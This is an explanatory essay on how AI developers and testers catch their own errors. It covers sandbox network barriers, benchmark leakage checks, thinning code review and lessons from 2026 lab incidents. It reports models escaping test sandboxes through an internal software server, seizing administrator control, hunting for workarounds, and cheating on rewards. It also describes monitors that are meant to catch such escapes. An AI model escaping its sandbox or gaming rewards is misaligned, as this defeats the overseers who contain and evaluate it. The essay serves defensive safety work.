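In a related criticism of Article 14, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier questioned in 2025 whether the law should require only awareness of automation bias, when a system's design and the setting in which it is used also help cause the bias. In *AI Watchdog*, awareness and behaviour did not change together, which gives their doubts some support. The timely warnings made people follow the chatbot less, but these people reported no more awareness of manipulation than the others. Groups that had learned about manipulation in advance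 flagged it more often, but the drop in how often they followed the chatbot was not statistically significant.

Defenders of the Act can reply that awareness is only one item on the list and that Article 14 begins with design. If a supplier displays a diagnosis above the patient's notes and puts a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, a regulator could argue that the design prevents effective oversight. This reply has merit, but Article 14 does not specify which designs are good enough. Jerry and colleagues complain that the Act gives limited guidance on how to build effective oversight into a system, and that oversight in practice is often a single approval step with little information and little power to intervene.

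Nuclear guidance calls for more evidence. According to Stein, in its human factors reviews the NRC expects a plant to justify each decision to automate a task, assess the monitoring this leaves to operators, and demonstrate that they can take over when the automation fails. Separate guidance covers how displays should present uncertainty and keep operators engaged. These documents apply to the companies that run plants, but Stein wants the NRC to hold its own staff to the same standards when they use AI.

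A similar demonstration for other uses of AI would need a standard to meet. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants missed the first standard while the AI was working well, getting 81% right against the AI's 90%, and missed the second once the AI started to fail.

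## Which safeguards help developers and testers catch their own errors?

Developers, unlike most users, can rebuild the system they work on so that an error becomes impossible or harmless, as Chapanis did with the levers in the B-17. Such a barrier still works when everyone is tired. A checklist works only if someone reads it properly, and a company can learn from an incident only if someone notices it.

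In an invented example, a contractor is preparing a hacking test for an AI laboratory. One program needs an update from the internet, so the contractor's engineer changes a line in the network settings from "block" to "allow". He believes this is harmless because he thinks a filter on the platform stops all traffic except updates. The laboratory's staff believe the same, since the design document describes the filter. But somebody removed the filter a month ago, so the change connects the machine to the open internet.

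### Barriers that need no attention

The best place to block outgoing traffic is in the network around the test machine. If that network drops all outgoing traffic, an engineer who removes the machine's own filter to run an update will find that the update still fails. He then has to ask for an exception, and someone may discover that the filter is gone.

A start-up check would also stop this test. Before each run, the machine tries to reach an outside address, and the run starts only if that fails. This tests the connection itself, so it works even though both organisations believe the filter is in place. Checking only that the design document lists a filter would repeat their mistake.

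Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic has asked partners who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and verify the block before every evaluation. It also asks them to word the limits in a prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if an engineer's change gives the model internet access, which would make the claim false. The instruction is a weak barrier, though, because it works only if the model obeys it.

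Barriers around a model under test often fail because of a route that someone left open on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software, and the models got onto the internet through it. A start-up check that only tried to load an ordinary website would have passed. Anthropic therefore wants partners to have the model look for a way out before a test, under close supervision and without internet access.

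A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not cover the contractor chats for eleven months. A filter's log is empty both when the filter is off and when it has found nothing to block. Developers can check that the filter is working by regularly sending a harmless test message that it should block.

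Developers and testers need to check more than once. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) notes that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can create a gap, as when one person removes a filter and another opens a connection. It recommends several independent controls for each security objective. Two controls that take their settings from the same file are not independent, since one wrong line can disable both.

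Strict barriers also hinder legitimate work. By mid-August, a significant number of OpenAI's workloads were still waiting for safer environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Such delays create pressure to grant exceptions, and each exception adds a route through the barriers that someone has to check.

### Automatic checks for leakage and broken tasks

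Software can look for leakage by comparing test questions with the training text. OpenAI's researchers did this for GPT-3 in 2020 by searching for shared runs of words. A bug in their filter made it miss some overlaps, and by the time they found out, retraining the model was too expensive. Even without bugs, such a filter misses reworded questions. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on rephrased test questions that simple word matching did not detect, and the model scored about as well as GPT-4.

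Other programs inspect the developer's code for leakage, meaning steps that let the test data influence the training data. Chenyang Yang and colleagues built one in 2022, ran it on more than 100,000 publicly shared data-analysis files, and found that leakage was common. These programs can find only the leakage patterns their makers thought of.

The usual automatic check for a faulty programming test is to run it on the original programmers' fix. If the fix fails, the test is broken. But this check can't reveal the most common flaw in SWE-bench Verified, where tests wrongly require details that the original fix always has. A second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, would reveal some of these flaws.

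Checking that tasks are solvable can prevent wrong scores, and it can also give models less reason to look for other ways to get the answers. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking evaluation behind the July breach. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the models discussed on an improvised message board while looking for such workarounds. Some of the 198 may be solvable but very hard. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle.

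By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze changes for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as broken set-ups and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It is also tightening the criteria for dismissing flags, because reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of them.

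None of these checks covers the network, so none would detect the contractor's change. At best, a model might solve a task that has no legitimate solution, and someone might ask how.

### Checklists that ask for evidence

Checklists mainly prevent lapses, and the best evidence for them comes from surgery. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues reported a fall from 0.71% to 0.65% at 101 hospitals in Ontario after the province required such checklists, a change that could be due to chance. The results may differ because the eight hospitals had joined a project to improve their teams' habits, while many in Ontario may only have added a form.

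Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a form in which researchers explain why each known type of leakage is absent from their study. Writing the explanations may help a researcher notice a problem, but someone who misunderstands leakage can fill in the form sincerely and still be wrong.

The contractor's case has the same weakness. Both organisations will honestly tick yes to "Is internet access blocked?", but they would have to run a connection test if the item required a test result from the past hour. Most items that record a belief could require a measurement instead.

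### When reviewers run out of time

Programmers normally submit a code change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this safeguard at a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

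Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of pull requests that people reviewed more than doubled between early 2025 and April 2026, but the number that got no human review rose about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people reviewed about 89 and left 11 unreviewed. By April 2026 there were 310, of which they reviewed about 211 and left 99 unreviewed. The median size of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

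The company's merge rate stayed flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But the flat merge rate is weak evidence that the missing reviews caused no harm. He and colleagues point out that the rate is a poor measure of quality once review becomes more lenient, because a bad change that a reviewer would once have rejected now counts as a success.

The revert rate is more informative because it counts changes that people later undid, but people can undo only the errors they notice. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, 50 of them harmful, and developers notice and revert 20. Later it merges 3,100 changes, 310 of them harmful, and developers revert 62. The revert rate is 2% both times, but the number of harmful changes left in the product has risen from 30 to 248. This can happen if people who read less code also notice fewer of its faults.

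The flat rates are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have reverted a larger share of changes if AI had filled the product with ones that broke it at once. The researchers also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. They acknowledge that such measures miss defects that surface later and code that is hard to maintain. These measures would miss even more in AI development, because a leaked test question raises a model's score without breaking anything.

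This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, but open-source projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for code changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for the rest, while the median regular contributor's code output grew by 183%. If comments per line fell by 54% for such a contributor, reviewers still wrote about 30% more comments on that person's work (2.83 × 0.46), spread over nearly three times as much code.

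Reviewers may also focus on the wrong changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, reports that most changes people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted changes from people with little responsibility for the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members.

The contractor's change is one line among hundreds. A hurried reviewer would approve it, and so would a careful one who trusted the design document. A reviewer who had never seen the document could catch the error by asking what stops the traffic.

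Bodkin and colleagues also propose testing whether people understand their own work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, who could not use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part of it, releases that depended on the work would have to wait. Auditing only a sample of projects would limit the effort required. If one project in five had this problem, auditors who examined ten at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one.

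This method is still a proposal, and people can understand a piece of work and still be wrong about it. The contractor and the laboratory could both explain the filter clearly and pass the audit. The method is better suited to the problem that most worries Bodkin and colleagues, which is that staff approve work they have never understood. They quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

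### The case for AI reviewers

AI reviewers don't get tired, and developers can run enough of them to read every change. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model trained to criticise code found more bugs than contractors paid to review it, although it also flagged some that didn't exist. The audit of FrontierMath also relied on an AI to find suspect problems.

An AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two language models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Using another company's model as the reviewer therefore helps less than developers might hope.

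People also share blind spots. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program that students had written separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A human reviewer whose blind spots differ from the AI's is still useful, but only if she keeps reviewing.

Suppose an AI author and an AI reviewer share a blind spot that contains half of all errors. The AI reviewer catches none of these and 80% of the rest. A human reviewer who reads every change catches half of each kind, so together they catch 70% of all errors. If she reads only a fifth of the changes because the AI has already approved them, together they catch 46%, not much less than the 50% she used to catch alone. But the share of blind-spot errors caught falls from 50% to 10%, which a company would hardly notice if it tracked only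 the total.

A developer could find out which kinds of error an AI reviewer misses by inserting known errors of different kinds and counting how many get through, as with the airport screeners. The developer could also give the reviewer different evidence from the author's. An AI that reads the contractor's settings alongside the design document will probably accept the filter, but one with permission to test the connection could discover that it is open.

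### Learning from incidents and near misses

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own errors confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Promptly reporting an unintentional violation usually also protects the pilot from a penalty. The scheme depends on people reporting mistakes that nobody else would have discovered, so it can collect near misses before the same error causes a crash.

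OpenAI's report shows that staff responded to several warnings before the July breach without learning enough from them. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and traced it to models that were misusing the software server during a hacking evaluation. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that the models had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, models reached the internet through the server again.

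They had fixed the known flaws but still assumed that the server was a safe link between the models and the outside world. OpenAI has since removed the server from that environment, and staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This should prevent a repeat of 27 June, unless false alarms become so common that staff learn to dismiss them quickly.

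A company can also apply a lesson in only one part of its work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a long-running model that had failed in new ways, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Yet according to OpenAI's report on the breach, the company's monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding and not on research workloads, where the breach began.

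Companies learn from one another's incidents too. Anthropic reviewed its tests only after OpenAI's disclosure, and Casar notes that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If that body collected confidential reports of near misses, as NASA does, companies would not have to wait for a public disclosure.

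If the model in the contractor's test never tries the open connection, nobody may learn that it was there. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. Anthropic would have left these in place if it had investigated only cases of actual harm.

### What the laboratories changed after the summer of 2026

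The companies' accounts mix finished work with plans. The "Changes made" list in OpenAI's incident report includes several tools the company was still developing. The table separates finished work from plans.

| Company and date | Measure | Status, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 31 August | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the test and alerts a person | In place for internal hacking evaluations |
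| Anthropic, 31 August | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal hacking tests | In place |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Fixes for misconfigurations found in internal tests | Under way |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Controls against staff accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards | Being built |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Removal of the software server from the research environment | Done |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions during training and testing | Partly in place, expanding |
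| OpenAI, 26 August | A tool to halt every evaluation of one kind at once | Being developed |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Rules on which behaviour staff must escalate | Being developed |
| OpenAI, 18 November | No live internet access during frontier training | In place |
| OpenAI, 18 November | A safety review before a model moves to the next stage | In place |

In a later update, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution, to see how a model behaves when people make this kind of error. The November entries come from *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where OpenAI also says that teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the training environment.

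OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models being watched, Help Net Security reports.

OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases for training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said such documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, the company said it had introduced them.

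OpenAI's September guidelines build disagreement into the process. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that another team member looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Each senior reviewer can veto the run, and training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice. Mowshowitz thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but doubts whether they would be enough.

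A dissenter could still share the contractor's mistake. If the safety case cites the design document as evidence that the test machine is offline, she may challenge every step except that one. She is more likely to catch the error if the rules require a recent measurement for every claim about the network.

Outsiders have checked only part of this. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. That period excludes the events in which human error is easiest to find, namely the warnings in May and June and the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after learning what to look for. As of 31 August, Anthropic was still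 planning an independent review by METR.

Mowshowitz quotes a press report that in September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's new restrictions and questioned a public chatbot, and that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.
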